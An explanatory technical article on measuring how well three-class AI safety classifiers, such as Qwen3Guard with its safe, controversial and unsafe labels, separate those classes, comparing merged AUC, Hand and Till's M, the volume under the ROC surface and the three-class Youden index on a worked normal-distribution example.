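# Overlap measures and AUC for judging how well a safety classifier separates three output classes

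## Safety classifiers with three output classes

A safety classifier, also commonly called a guard model, is a model that labels text by how harmful it is. Developers use one to check what a user has typed or what a chatbot is about to answer, and researchers use them to grade how safely other models behave. Most guard models have two output classes, safe and unsafe. Some have a third class in the middle, for text that one company would block and another would allow.

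For two classes, the standard summary of a classifier's performance is the AUC, which measures how often a harmful text gets a higher score than a harmless one. Its three-class extensions assume that scores rise from safe, through the middle class, to unsafe. If the middle class falls elsewhere on the scale, these extensions can rate a classifier poorly even when it separates the three classes well. Overlap measures compare the score distributions of the classes directly, so they do not need this assumption.

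### From a text to a score

*SalamahBench* (Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues, 2026), a safety test for Arabic language models, explains that a guard model can check either the user's prompt or the chatbot's response. It can read the response whole, or token by token while the chatbot is still writing (a token is a word or a fragment of one). The guard model returns a safety label, usually with a harm category such as violence or privacy. Some guard models also report whether the response was a refusal.

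Many guard models are themselves language models, so the label arrives as a generated word. A word gives no ranking among the texts that received it. *TWGuard* (2026), a case study of guard models in a local linguistic setting, gets round this by taking the probability that the model gave to its first output token. Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FlexGuard*, use a closely related formula. Before choosing a word, a language model computes a raw number, a logit, for every candidate. If a is the logit for "unsafe" and b the logit for "safe", then

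p(unsafe) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ).

With a = 2.0 and b = 0.5, this comes to 0.82. The text's score is this number, before any cut-off, and a higher score is meant to indicate more harmful text.

Commercial services often return coarser outputs. For *SEA-SafeguardBench*, a benchmark for Southeast Asian languages, Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025) had to convert Google Model Armor's four risk levels into the scores 0, 0.33, 0.66 and 1. A four-value scale produces many tied scores.

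A three-class guard can give a score vector with one probability per class, adding up to 1. This vector can be reduced to a single score in more than one way, and the choice can change which text ranks as more harmful. Suppose the probabilities of safe, controversial and unsafe are (0.5, 0.1, 0.4) for text A and (0.1, 0.7, 0.2) for text B. Text A ranks as more harmful by the probability of unsafe (0.4 against 0.2), but text B ranks as more harmful by the probability of anything other than safe (0.9 against 0.5).

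*BanglaVeilGuard* (2026), a guard for Bangla prompts, refuses a prompt when the probability of unsafe is at least 0.43. Otherwise, it sends the prompt for review if the largest of the three class probabilities is 0.55 or less. The prompts sent for review are therefore those the classifier is unsure about, which are not necessarily moderately harmful.

Other software assigns each label a fixed score instead of using the probabilities. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Qwen3Guard-Stream* describes a wrapper that maps safe to 0, controversial to 0.5 and unsafe to 1 on a "canonical risk axis". The order and equal spacing of the classes are assumptions written into the code.

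### Thresholds, error rates and AUC

The density and the cumulative distribution are two standard ways to describe how the scores of all the texts in one class are distributed. The density is a curve, and the area under it over any interval equals the share of the class with scores in that interval, so the total area is 1. The cumulative distribution, F(t), is the share of the class scoring t or less. It rises from 0 to 1 as t increases.

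The guard flags every text that scores above a threshold t. The true-positive rate is the share of unsafe texts that it flags, which is 1 − F(t) for the unsafe class. The false-positive rate is the share of safe texts that it flags, which is 1 − F(t) for the safe class. Lowering t never reduces either rate, so lowering it to catch more unsafe texts may also flag more safe ones.

Guard-model papers mostly report F1, which needs a threshold. It combines recall, which is another name for the true-positive rate, with precision, the share of flagged texts that really are unsafe. Written as counts,

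F1 = 2 × (unsafe texts flagged) / (all texts flagged + all unsafe texts).

Papers usually report F1 as a percentage. F1 depends on the threshold, and the usual threshold of 0.5 can be a poor choice. Tasawong and colleagues found that the F1 of two guard models, ShieldGemma 9B and LlamaGuard-3 8B, peaked at a threshold of around 0.1 and fell at higher thresholds. F1 also depends on how common unsafe texts are in the test set, because adding safe texts adds false alarms, which lowers precision.

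AUC avoids both problems. Draw one unsafe text and one safe text at random, with scores U and S. Then

AUC = P(U > S) + ½ P(U = S).

For example, a classifier might give three safe texts scores of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and two unsafe texts scores of 0.6 and 0.9. There are six pairs of one unsafe and one safe text. The unsafe text at 0.9 scores higher than all three safe texts, which counts as 3. The one at 0.6 scores higher than two safe texts and ties with the third, which counts as 2.5 because a tie counts as half. The total is 5.5 out of 6, so the AUC is 0.917.

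The name "area under the curve" comes from a second way of computing the same number. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate for every possible threshold. With the five texts, a threshold of 0.7 flags only the text at 0.9, so the true-positive rate is 0.5 and the false-positive rate is 0. A threshold of 0.5 flags both unsafe texts and one safe one, so the rates are 1 and 1/3. The area under the straight lines joining (0, 0), (0, 0.5), (1/3, 1) and (1, 1) is 0.25 + 0.667, which is 0.917 again.

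An AUC of 0.5 is what random scores would give, and an AUC of 1 means that every unsafe text scores higher than every safe one. AUC depends only on how the scores are ranked. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) relies on this property when it uses AUC to compare whole models rather than texts, because switching to a judge that scores uniformly more harshly doesn't change the AUC. An AUC near 0 means that the classifier separates the two classes almost perfectly but gives the safe texts the higher scores.

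### How Qwen3Guard got its controversial class

The best-documented three-class safety classifier is Qwen3Guard, which Alibaba's Qwen team released in 2025 in sizes of 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters. One version writes its verdict as text. The other, for live monitoring, has classification layers that output a score vector after every token. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) defines unsafe content as content considered harmful in most scenarios, and safe content as content considered harmless in most scenarios. The third class, controversial, covers content whose "harmfulness may be context-dependent or subject to disagreement across different applications".

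The team had more than 1.19 million training samples, some labeled by people and many by a vote among Qwen models, but hardly any fell in the class between safe and unsafe. So they created labels for that class, starting from the observation that the mix of training data changes how tolerant a model is. When they doubled the share of safe examples from an even split, the resulting model let through borderline texts that the model trained on the even split had called unsafe.

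The team split the data into halves, A and B. They trained two models on A with different mixes of safe and unsafe examples, so that one flags more text (strict) and the other flags less (loose). They then ran both models on B. If the two labels matched, the text kept that label, and if they conflicted, it was labelled controversial. The team then swapped the halves and repeated the process. Afterwards, they split the data once more and used a larger model, Qwen3-32B, as a teacher to clean up labelling errors.

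The write-up is inconsistent about which mix produces which model. In the preliminary experiment, extra safe examples make a model permissive, but in the description of the procedure, they produce the strict model. This makes little difference to the meaning of the "controversial" label, because either way it marks texts on which the two models disagree.

But that is a peculiar definition of a class. Treat the two models, roughly, as one scoring rule g with two thresholds, a low one for the strict model and a high one for the loose model. A text x is then controversial when

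low < g(x) ≤ high.

The class consists of texts near the labelling models' own decision boundary, which a Qwen model labels differently when the training mix changes. The written definition covers texts on which people and applications disagree, and these may not be the same texts. There is also no reason to expect a different classifier, with other training data and another policy, to give the texts in this class middling scores. It might score half of them as clearly harmless and the other half as clearly harmful.

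Something like that does happen with another middle class. Tasawong and colleagues had four annotators label prompts and responses about local taboos as safe, sensitive or harmful. The final label was sensitive when a majority chose it or when there was no clear majority, and about half of the prompts received that label. They expected guard models to give sensitive texts mid-range scores, but none of the three models they examined did so, and the models frequently scored these texts as clearly safe or clearly harmful. The result does not carry over directly to Qwen3Guard, because the material is culturally specific and these guards had only safe and unsafe to choose from. It does show that human annotators can judge a class to be intermediate even though few of its members have intermediate scores. An average would hide this, since a class with half its scores near 0 and half near 1 averages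 0.5.

### Strict and loose modes

In use, the third class is mostly merged into the other two. According to Qwen's announcement of the model, the label is meant to let users reclassify controversial texts as safe or unsafe to suit their application. Strict mode counts these texts as unsafe, and loose mode counts them as safe. The table gives the F1 scores that the Qwen Team reports for the 8-billion-parameter generative model on seven public sets of English prompts.

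| Benchmark | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 68.8 | 81.3 |
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.1 | 82.5 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 99.5 | 97.4 |
| HarmBench | 100.0 | 98.5 |
| WildGuardTest | 88.9 | 85.6 |
| Average | 86.2 | 86.3 |

Loose mode scores 14 points higher than strict mode on ToxicChat, while strict mode scores 15 points higher on Aegis. The team attributes this to the benchmarks' different policies, with Aegis following a stringent one and OpenAI Moderation a permissive one, and this explanation seems right. The modes differ less on responses, by at most 6.3 points across the English sets.

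The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives a headline average of 90.0, based on the better of the model's two modes on each benchmark. Using a single mode throughout gives an average of 86.2 or 86.3, depending on the mode. Either would have put Qwen3Guard second to its strongest competitor, PolyGuard-Qwen-7B, which has only one mode and averages 87.0. Choosing the mode for each benchmark is defensible in that a company that knows its own policy can pick the mode that matches it. However, the better mode is only known after scoring both against the benchmark's labels, and the competitors got only one score per benchmark.

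The same problem affects the team's test of whether the third label helps. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model without the label, and it scored 71.1 on ToxicChat and 86.1 on Aegis. The version with the label scored 66.2 strict and 80.9 loose on ToxicChat, and 90.9 strict and 75.3 loose on Aegis. The two-class model's score falls between the strict and loose scores on both benchmarks, as expected if its threshold is somewhere in the middle of the band. Moving that threshold for each benchmark might have produced much of the same gain.

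Ding and colleagues provide a partial check on whether a third label is more useful than an adjustable score. They built a test set with five human-verified tiers of severity (benign, low, moderate, high and extreme) and scored guards under three policies. The strictest policy accepts only benign texts, the middle one also accepts low, and the most lenient accepts moderate as well. On prompts, choosing the better of Qwen3Guard's two modes for each policy gives an average F1 of 73.6, while tuning a threshold on p(unsafe) for each policy instead gives 75.1. On responses, the better mode scores higher, at 77.8 compared with 76.6 for the tuned threshold. These figures do not clearly show a large advantage for the third label.

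Their tiers also give rare evidence of where the controversial class lies. On prompts, it behaves as a middle class should: strict mode has a much higher F1 under the tightest policy (82.6 against 58.0), and loose mode has a higher F1 under the most lenient (66.7 against 54.8). On responses, loose mode scores higher under all three policies, even the tightest (70.6 against 69.0). Moving a group of texts from flagged to passed raises F1 only if the share of truly unsafe texts in the group is below half the old F1. So if both scores come from the same Qwen3Guard outputs, annotators judged fewer than about 35% of the responses it labeled controversial to be anything other than benign, compared with half of all responses in the test set. The gap is only 1.6 points, so this is only a hint that the class can sit in a different place for responses than for prompts.

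Evaluations usually don't show this because they merge the three classes into two before scoring, and they don't all merge them the same way. *EduZone* (2026), an evaluation of AI for schools, lets only safe texts through. Tasawong and colleagues count sensitive prompts as safe and sensitive responses as harmful. *Safety Reconstructed* (September 2026), a comparison that includes Qwen3Guard, uses F1 at a threshold of 0.5 and the area under the precision-recall curve, both of which require two-class labels.

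The merged class can be large. When Abdelnasser and colleagues used Qwen3Guard to grade 49,620 responses from the Arabic model Karnak 1, it labeled 4,531 unsafe and 5,292 controversial. The measured rate of harmful responses is therefore 9.1% in loose mode and 19.8% in strict mode. To validate the grader, they collected human labels for 1,440 responses, and strict mode matched 84.7% of them. The human labels were only safe or unsafe, so they did not separately test the controversial label, which accounts for more than half of the strict figure for Karnak 1.

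When the answer key has only two classes, it labels no text as controversial, so a classifier cannot be marked wrong for missing a controversial text. The strict and loose F1 scores do not show whether the texts that people find controversial get scores between those of the other two classes, or how much their scores overlap with either class's. The ordering and the overlap may also vary by harm category.

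### A running example

Three known distributions make it possible to compare the measures exactly. Suppose a classifier scores texts on an open-ended scale, and the scores in each class follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with standard deviation 1. The mean is 0 for safe texts, 2 for controversial texts and 4 for unsafe texts. The density of a class with mean m is

f(x) = exp(−(x − m)² / 2) / √(2π),

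so the three densities are copies of one curve, each two standard deviations to the right of the last. The units are arbitrary. A probability p can be put on a scale of this kind by taking its log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), which keeps every text in the same rank and so leaves AUC alone.

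## How AUC is extended from two classes to three

Ordinary AUC compares two classes at a time, so a three-class classifier has three AUCs: safe against controversial, controversial against unsafe, and safe against unsafe. In the running example, one formula gives all of them. The difference between two independent scores with standard deviation 1 follows a normal distribution with standard deviation √2. If the class means are d apart, then

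AUC = Φ(d / √2),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution of the standard normal curve. Neighbouring classes are 2 apart, which gives 0.921, and safe and unsafe are 4 apart, which gives 0.998.

Most users want one number instead of three. Some methods compute it from a single score per text and others from the score vector, and they differ in where they assume the controversial class belongs.

### Merging two classes

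The simplest method turns the problem back into a two-class one. Strict merging puts controversial texts with the unsafe ones, and loose merging puts them with the safe ones, just as in the two modes of Qwen3Guard. The result is an ordinary AUC on the single score. Let S, C and U be the scores of a random safe, controversial and unsafe text, and let w be the share of controversial texts in the merged class. Then

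strict AUC = w × P(C > S) + (1 − w) × P(U > S).

With equal class sizes, w is one half, so the strict AUC is the average of 0.921 and 0.998, which is 0.960. The loose AUC is also 0.960 because the example is symmetric.

The w in the formula makes a merged AUC, unlike an ordinary one, depend on how common each class is, because the class sizes determine the mix inside the merged class. If 80% of the texts are safe, 15% controversial and 5% unsafe, the same classifier, with the same three score distributions, now has a strict AUC of 0.940 and a loose AUC of 0.986. A gap between two benchmarks' merged AUCs may therefore reflect only how many borderline texts each one contains.

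A merged AUC also ignores how well the classifier separates the two classes it combines. If the mean for the controversial texts in the example rises to 4, the same as for the unsafe texts, the classifier can no longer tell these two classes apart, yet its strict AUC rises to 0.998. The loose AUC falls to 0.749, which is a good reason to report both.

Medical researchers faced this problem earlier. *Generalization of Youden index for multiple-class classification problems* (Nakas, Dalrymple-Alford and colleagues, 2013) studied a screening test for Parkinson's disease patients, who may have normal cognition, mild impairment or dementia. The usual analysis merged the mildly impaired patients with one of the other groups. The paper calls this "less than satisfactory" when the aim is to treat people before they progress to dementia, since the mildly impaired are the most likely to progress. A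 company that wants to send controversial texts to a human reviewer similarly needs to identify the middle output class.

### One class against the rest

A second method computes three merged AUCs, each comparing one class with the other two combined, and usually averages them. For the safe and unsafe classes, this repeats the strict and loose AUCs. A single score fails for the controversial class. A controversial text outscores a safe one with probability 0.921 and an unsafe one with probability 0.079, so with equal class sizes the controversial class's AUC is exactly 0.5. Random scores would give the same result, even though the classifier separates the classes quite well.

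The method therefore needs the score vector, so that it can rank texts by p(controversial) when the controversial class is the one in question. In the running example, the ideal vector for equal class sizes comes from Bayes' rule:

p(controversial) = f_C(x) / (f_S(x) + f_C(x) + f_U(x)),

where the f's are the three densities at score x. This probability peaks at 0.79 when the score is 2 and falls off equally on both sides. A controversial text thus outranks a safe one whenever its score lies closer to 2. With a = 0.921, the chance of that is a² + (1 − a)² = 0.855, and by symmetry the figure against unsafe texts is the same. The probability of safe falls steadily as the score rises and the probability of unsafe climbs steadily, so those two classes keep their 0.960. The average of the three is 0.925.

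The controversial class does worse here than in the pairwise comparisons on the original score because texts are now ranked by how controversial they look instead of how harmful they are, which is harder for this classifier. For example, the original score correctly ranks a controversial text scoring 3.5 above a safe text scoring 0.8. But 0.8 is closer to 2 than 3.5 is, so the safe text gets the higher probability of being controversial (0.40 against 0.27), and the pair counts as an error.

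The AUC function in the widely used Python library scikit-learn, *roc_auc_score*, stops with an error on three-class data unless the user chooses between one-against-rest and a pairwise average. According to its documentation, one-against-rest is sensitive to class sizes even when each class counts equally in the average, because class sizes still affect the make-up of each "rest". By default, the function expects the probability columns in numerical or alphabetical order of the labels, and the alphabetical order here is controversial, safe, unsafe. If the user supplies the columns as safe, controversial, unsafe, the first two classes are swapped without any warning. Coding safe, controversial and unsafe as 0, 1 and 2 avoids this.

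### Hand and Till's M

Hand and Till (2001) proposed the pairwise average in *A Simple Generalisation of the Area Under the ROC Curve*. They liked AUC because it doesn't require specifying how serious each kind of mistake is. This is hard to specify with two classes, and they thought it usually impossible with three or more, so they wanted an extension that doesn't require it either.

Their building block is A(i | j), the probability that a random member of class j gets a lower p(i) than a random member of class i. With two classes A(i | j) and A(j | i) are equal, because the two probabilities add up to 1. With three classes they generally differ. Since the classes have no built-in order, there is no reason to prefer one over the other, and Hand and Till take the average:

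A(i, j) = [A(i | j) + A(j | i)] / 2.

M is then the average of A(i, j) over all pairs of classes (three pairs for three classes). M is 0.5 for chance-level separation and 1 for perfect separation.

In the running example, ranking safe and controversial texts by p(safe) gives an AUC of 0.921, and ranking them by p(controversial) gives 0.855, so the average for this pair is 0.888. The average is also 0.888 for controversial and unsafe texts, and it is 0.998 for safe and unsafe texts. M is the mean of these three averages, 0.925.

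This equals the one-against-rest average because, with equal class sizes, both measures are the mean of the same six numbers A(i | j). The two measures can differ when the class sizes are unequal, because M compares classes only in pairs and so does not depend on their relative sizes.

Hand and Till's own illustration gives a slightly different answer. They took classes with normal scores whose means are equally spaced, which with three classes and a spacing of 2 is exactly the running example, and derived

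M = [2Φ(2/√2) + Φ(4/√2)] / 3 = 0.947.

Their formula simplifies their definition by ranking every pair on one shared score. The 0.022 difference comes from ranking the middle class by its own probability. Comparing a published M with this formula requires knowing which version the software computed.

The larger weakness of M is the averaging. Consider two invented classifiers with these pairwise AUCs:

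| Pair | Classifier X | Classifier Y |
|---|---|---|
| Safe, controversial | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| Safe, unsafe | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Controversial, unsafe | 0.70 | 0.89 |
| M | 0.89 | 0.89 |

The two classifiers have the same M, but X is clearly better for a children's app that blocks everything except safe texts. X is a poor choice for a service that blocks unsafe texts but lets controversial ones through, because it often confuses the two.

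In *Comparing Three-class Diagnostic Tests by Three-way ROC Analysis* (2000), Dreiseitl, Ohno-Machado and Binder trained neural networks to sort images of skin lesions into common moles, atypical moles and melanomas. One network separated atypical moles from common ones with an AUC of 0.895 and from melanomas with 0.929, but its AUC for common moles against melanomas was only 0.768. The average of 0.864 looks respectable, even though the weakest pair is the one where a mistake could be fatal. Common moles and melanomas are also at opposite ends of a scale from harmless to dangerous, so one would expect them to be the easiest pair to separate.

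The choice of summary can also change which classifier ranks highest. Hand and Till compared three standard classification methods on eight data sets, and on four of them the ranking by M differed from the ranking by proportion of correct classifications. On a four-class data set of car evaluations, logistic regression had the highest proportion correct and the lowest M.

### The ROC surface and its volume

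The ROC surface handles all three classes at once, whereas the measures so far reduce the problem to comparisons between two groups. According to *Developments in ROC Surface Analysis and Assessment of Diagnostic Markers* (Nakas, 2014), Scurfield introduced it in 1996 in a theoretical paper with no application, and it got very little attention. Mossman independently developed a similar method for medical diagnosis in *Three-way ROCs* (1999). Dreiseitl and colleagues then worked out how to test whether two classifiers differ, and in 2004 Nakas and Yiannoutsos unified the earlier versions and extended them to any number of ordered classes.

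The construction uses two thresholds, t₁ < t₂, on a single score. Call a text safe if it scores t₁ or less, controversial if it scores above t₁ but no more than t₂, and unsafe if it scores above t₂. With F for the cumulative distributions, the three correct-classification rates are

- safe: F_S(t₁)
- controversial: F_C(t₂) − F_C(t₁)
- unsafe: 1 − F_U(t₂).

In the running example, thresholds of 1 and 3 give rates of 0.841, 0.683 and 0.841. Raising the upper threshold to 3.5 increases the rate for controversial texts to 0.775 but lowers the rate for unsafe texts to 0.691. Each pair of thresholds gives one point in a cube with sides of length 1. Together, the points form the surface, and the VUS is the volume under it.

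The volume has a simple meaning as a probability, and the derivation is short. Treat the safe and unsafe rates as the two horizontal directions and the controversial rate as the height. The base of the cube has area 1, so the volume equals the average height over the base. Now pick a point on the base uniformly at random. Picking the safe rate uniformly amounts to using the score of a random safe text as t₁, because F_S turns random safe scores into uniform numbers. In the same way, t₂ becomes the score of a random unsafe text. The height at that point is the chance that a random controversial text scores between the two, or zero if t₁ is above t₂. Averaging over all the points gives

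VUS = P(S < C < U).

So VUS is the probability that one random text from each class falls in the expected order. To compute it, take a controversial text with score x. The share of safe texts below it is F_S(x) and the share of unsafe texts above it is 1 − F_U(x). Inácio de Carvalho, de Carvalho and Branscum (2018), in *Bayesian Bootstrap Inference for the ROC Surface*, build their estimator of the surface on these two shares. VUS is their product, averaged over the controversial class:

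VUS = ∫ F_S(x) (1 − F_U(x)) f_C(x) dx.

For the running example this is 0.843. A trio is out of order if the controversial text scores below the safe one (probability 0.079) or above the unsafe one (also 0.079), and both happen about 3 times in 10,000. Subtracting the first two probabilities from 1 and adding back the third confirms this value.

If the scores carry no information, all six orders of a trio are equally likely, so the VUS is 1/6. The geometry gives the same value. When the three distributions are identical, the three rates add up to 1 at every pair of thresholds, so the surface is a flat triangle that cuts a corner with a volume of 1/6 off the cube. With k ordered classes, the chance value is 1/k!, which would be 1/120 for the five severity tiers of Ding and colleagues.

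On test data, VUS is estimated as the fraction of trios, each with one text from every class, whose scores are in the right order (safe lowest, unsafe highest). Suppose two safe texts score 0.1 and 0.4, two controversial texts 0.3 and 0.6, and two unsafe texts 0.6 and 0.9. Of the eight possible trios, four are in the right order. In two more, the safe text scores lowest but the other two tie at 0.6, and Nakas counts each of these trios as one half. In the last two, the safe text scores above the controversial one, so they count as zero. The estimate is therefore 5/8, or 0.625. A trio with all three scores tied counts as 1/6. The rules for ties matter most for guards that return only a few risk levels, because their scores tie more often.

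VUS values look low to anyone used to AUC. Dreiseitl and colleagues calculated that an AUC of 0.8 corresponds to a VUS of about 0.55. That conversion assumes that all three pairs of classes are equally hard to separate, which is possible for a classifier that outputs three probabilities. It doesn't carry over to a single score, where the argument about trios out of order shows that

VUS ≥ P(C > S) + P(U > C) − 1.

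If both neighbouring AUCs are 0.8, the VUS cannot be below 0.60. It also can't exceed the smaller of the two AUCs, so one badly separated neighbouring pair makes the VUS low but doesn't necessarily make M low. If each classifier's neighbouring AUCs in the table above came from a single score, the VUS would lie between 0.68 and 0.70 for X and between 0.78 and 0.89 for Y.

### The three-class Youden index

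VUS averages over all thresholds, including many that nobody would use. The three-class Youden index looks only at the best pair. It is the highest value of

F_S(t₁) + [F_C(t₂) − F_C(t₁)] + [1 − F_U(t₂)]

over all t₁ < t₂. It is 1 for a useless score and 3 for a perfect one.

The sum can be rearranged as 1 + [F_S(t₁) − F_C(t₁)] + [F_C(t₂) − F_U(t₂)], where each bracket contains only one threshold. When the order holds, each threshold can therefore be set separately to maximize the sum. The best t₁ is where the safe and controversial densities cross, and the best t₂ is where the controversial and unsafe densities cross. In the running example these points are 1 and 3, and each bracket equals 0.683. The index is 2.37, so the average correct-classification rate at these thresholds is 0.79.

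The literature uses more than one scale for this index. Nakas and colleagues subtract 1, so the index runs from 0 to 2 and equals the sum of the two-class Youden indices for the neighbouring pairs. The running example scores 1.37 on that scale. Nakas reports that Luo and Xiong halve this version to get a range of 0 to 1, on which the example would score 0.68.

Unlike VUS, the index provides usable thresholds. In the Parkinson's study of 140 patients, the best thresholds on the 30-point cognitive test were 21 and 25. They correctly classified 83% of the patients with dementia, 53% of those with mild impairment and 75% of those with normal cognition. The three proportions sum to 2.11. The VUS was 0.717.

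The sum can hide a weak class, though, much as M can hide a weak pair. Nakas gives an example in which a blood marker was used to separate healthy people, patients with pancreatitis and patients with pancreatic cancer. At the best thresholds, it correctly classified 80% of the healthy people and 82.5% of the cancer patients, but only 30% of those with pancreatitis. The index was 1.93 on the 1-to-3 scale, and the VUS was 0.528, more than three times its chance value. Neither number shows that the marker missed most of the middle group. A report on a safety classifier valued mainly for its middle class should therefore give the three rates alongside the index.

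### What each measure takes for granted

The table collects the values for the running example with equal class sizes.

| Measure | Input | Order assumed | Chance | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict merged AUC | score | safe below both others | 0.5 | 0.960 |
| Loose merged AUC | score | unsafe above both others | 0.5 | 0.960 |
| One against rest, averaged | score vector | none | 0.5 | 0.925 |
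| Hand and Till's M | score vector | none | 0.5 | 0.925 |
| VUS | score | safe, controversial, unsafe | 1/6 | 0.843 |
| Three-class Youden index | score | safe, controversial, unsafe | 1 | 2.37 |

All six rows describe the same classifier, so the differences between them say nothing about quality.

The measures that use a single score fix a direction in advance. VUS and the Youden index fix the full order of the three classes, and *The underlap coefficient as a measure of a biomarker's discriminatory ability* (2025) criticises both for relying on stochastic ordering. A merged AUC fixes only part of the order. The strict merged AUC places safe texts lowest and leaves the other two classes unordered. Nakas describes a three-class measure, the umbrella volume, that also fixes only the position of the safe class. It is the probability that the safe text scores lowest in a random trio. Its chance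 value is 1/3, and its value in the running example is 0.920.

M and the one-against-rest AUCs avoid the assumption by using a different ranking for each class, so they do not describe any single score. A high M shows that the three probabilities together contain the information needed to separate the classes, but a moderator who sorts a queue of texts by one number may still not find the worst ones at the top.

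A guard that returns only p(unsafe), or a commercial service that returns a risk level, gives no probability for the controversial class. M therefore can't be computed in its standard form, even when the test texts have three-class labels. The remaining options are the measures that use a single score and plain pairwise AUCs on that score.

The name VUS is used for two different measures, which has caused some confusion. Dreiseitl and colleagues used networks that gave each lesion three probabilities instead of a single score. They plotted these probabilities as a point in a triangle with one corner per class, and counted a trio as correct if matching each point to its own class's corner gave a shorter total distance than any other matching. This rule needs no order, and they presented their method as suitable for any three classes. Nakas, who defines VUS by two thresholds on one score, writes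 that the claim that it works for unordered classes "seems to be flawed". He is right about VUS as he defines it, because P(S < C < U) assumes an order. His objection doesn't apply to the matching rule, which is a different measure that happens to have the same chance value.

### What safety-classifier papers report

Papers on safety classifiers from 2025 and 2026 mostly report two-class measures, most commonly F1. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives strict and loose F1, and plots precision and recall for four of its test sets. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark that tests guards on prompts, reasoning traces and final responses, reports F1 with false-positive and false-negative rates. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026), which introduces LR-Guard, uses F1 as its main measure and also reports precision, recall and both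 error rates.

*POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports recall, false-positive rate and F1 for 19 guards, but leaves out measures based on scores. A fair reason for this is that several of the commercial services, such as Azure Content Safety and Bedrock Guardrail, do not reveal a score, so a measure that needs one would have excluded them. The paper also notes that there is no clear evidence that a language model's token probabilities are calibrated, so that, for example, 80% of the texts given a 0.8 probability of being unsafe are unsafe. This reason is weaker because AUC and the area under the precision-recall curve depend only on the ranking of the texts, so they don't require calibration.

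Leaving scores out can make their results hard to interpret. For example, ShieldGemma 9B gets an F1 of 1.9 on their finance texts, with a recall of 1%. The model may be unable to recognise financial harms, or it may rank them well but give nearly all of them scores below the cut-off. The second explanation is plausible, since the same model did best at a very low threshold in tests by Tasawong and colleagues. An AUC could distinguish between these explanations, but F1 at one threshold cannot.

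Papers that report a measure covering all thresholds often use the area under the precision-recall curve, or AUPRC. This curve plots precision against recall as the threshold moves. *Safety Reconstructed* uses AUPRC to measure how well a guard ranks texts. *TWGuard* uses it to compare a fine-tuned guard with the model it came from, and also reports the false-positive rate, because its developers had found in deployment that false alarms annoy users and raise maintenance costs. Unlike AUC, AUPRC has the drawback that random scores get a value equal to the share of unsafe texts, which is 0.5 on a balanced test set and 0.05 when one text in twenty is unsafe. This makes AUPRC values hard to compare across test sets with different mixes.

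*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) reports AUC under the name AUROC. The paper examines what happens to a guardrail probe, a small classifier that works from a language model's internal activity, when developers update the model but leave the probe and its threshold unchanged. It reports AUROC alongside the error rates at the old threshold, and it counts a probe as damaged if its false-positive rate at least doubles or falls by at least half. For comparison, it also checks whether AUROC drops by 0.05 or more or is below 0.70 after the update.

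The running example shows why both kinds of number are needed. Suppose an update raises every score by 1 while the strict threshold stays at 1. The three classes are as far apart as before, so the AUCs, the VUS and the Youden index don't change. But the classifier now flags 50% of safe texts, up from 16%. This counts as damage under the study's rule, and neither AUROC check would detect it.

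## The ordering that these summaries assume

In the running example, the scores of the three classes form bell curves of the same shape, in the order that the single-score measures assume. With real scores, the classes may come in another order, or one class may spread over the whole scale.

### Two kinds of order

Stochastic ordering compares the classes at every threshold. It holds if

F_S(t) ≥ F_C(t) ≥ F_U(t) for every t.

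Since F(t) is the share of a class scoring t or less, every threshold then flags at least as large a share of unsafe texts as of controversial ones, and at least as large a share of controversial texts as of safe ones. The condition applies to shares, so many individual pairs of texts can still be out of order. In the running example, a random safe text scores higher than a random controversial one 8% of the time.

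For two classes, the ROC curve also shows whether this ordering holds. One class is stochastically above the other exactly when the curve never drops below the diagonal (Clémençon, Limnios and Vayatis, 2021, *Concentration Inequalities for Two-Sample Rank Processes with Application to Bipartite Ranking*). The AUC is then at least 0.5. But an AUC above 0.5 doesn't guarantee the ordering, because the curve can still dip below the diagonal in one stretch.

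Likelihood-ratio ordering is stricter, requiring that the ratios f_C(x) / f_S(x) and f_U(x) / f_C(x) never fall as x rises. The first ratio is how common the score x is among controversial texts divided by how common it is among safe ones. In the running example, the two ratios are exp(2x − 2) and exp(2x − 6), which rise for all x.

Likelihood-ratio ordering implies stochastic ordering. The safe and controversial densities each have a total area of 1, so neither can be higher everywhere. If the ratio of the controversial density to the safe density never falls as the score rises, there is a score x₀ below which the controversial density is no higher than the safe one and above which it is no lower. For a threshold t up to x₀, the controversial class has no more area to the left of t than the safe class, so F_C(t) ≤ F_S(t). For t above x₀, it has no less area to the right, which gives the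 same inequality. The same argument applies to the controversial and unsafe classes.

The converse is false. Suppose a service returns four risk levels, and the two upper classes are distributed like this:

| Risk level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controversial texts | 40% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Unsafe texts | 10% | 30% | 20% | 40% |
| Ratio, unsafe to controversial | 0.25 | 1.5 | 0.67 | 4 |

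Of the unsafe texts, 90% score above level 1, 60% above level 2 and 40% above level 3. For controversial texts, the shares are 60%, 40% and 10%, so stochastic ordering holds. But the likelihood ratio of unsafe to controversial falls from 1.5 at level 2 to 0.67 at level 3. If the two classes are equally common, a text at level 2 is therefore more likely to be unsafe than a text at level 3.

Thresholds may not give the best classification rule even when the classes are stochastically ordered. The best single threshold in the table classifies an average of 65% of each class correctly, while a rule that answers "unsafe" at levels 2 and 4 and "controversial" at levels 1 and 3 averages 70%. If we add a safe class that always scores below level 1, all three classes are stochastically ordered. The best pair of thresholds then has a Youden index (the sum of the three correct classification rates)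 of 2.3, while the alternating rule, extended to answer "safe" below level 1, reaches 2.4. The class with the highest density changes four times as the score rises, but two thresholds allow only two changes. Likelihood-ratio ordering rules this out, because the class with the highest density can then only move from safe towards unsafe.

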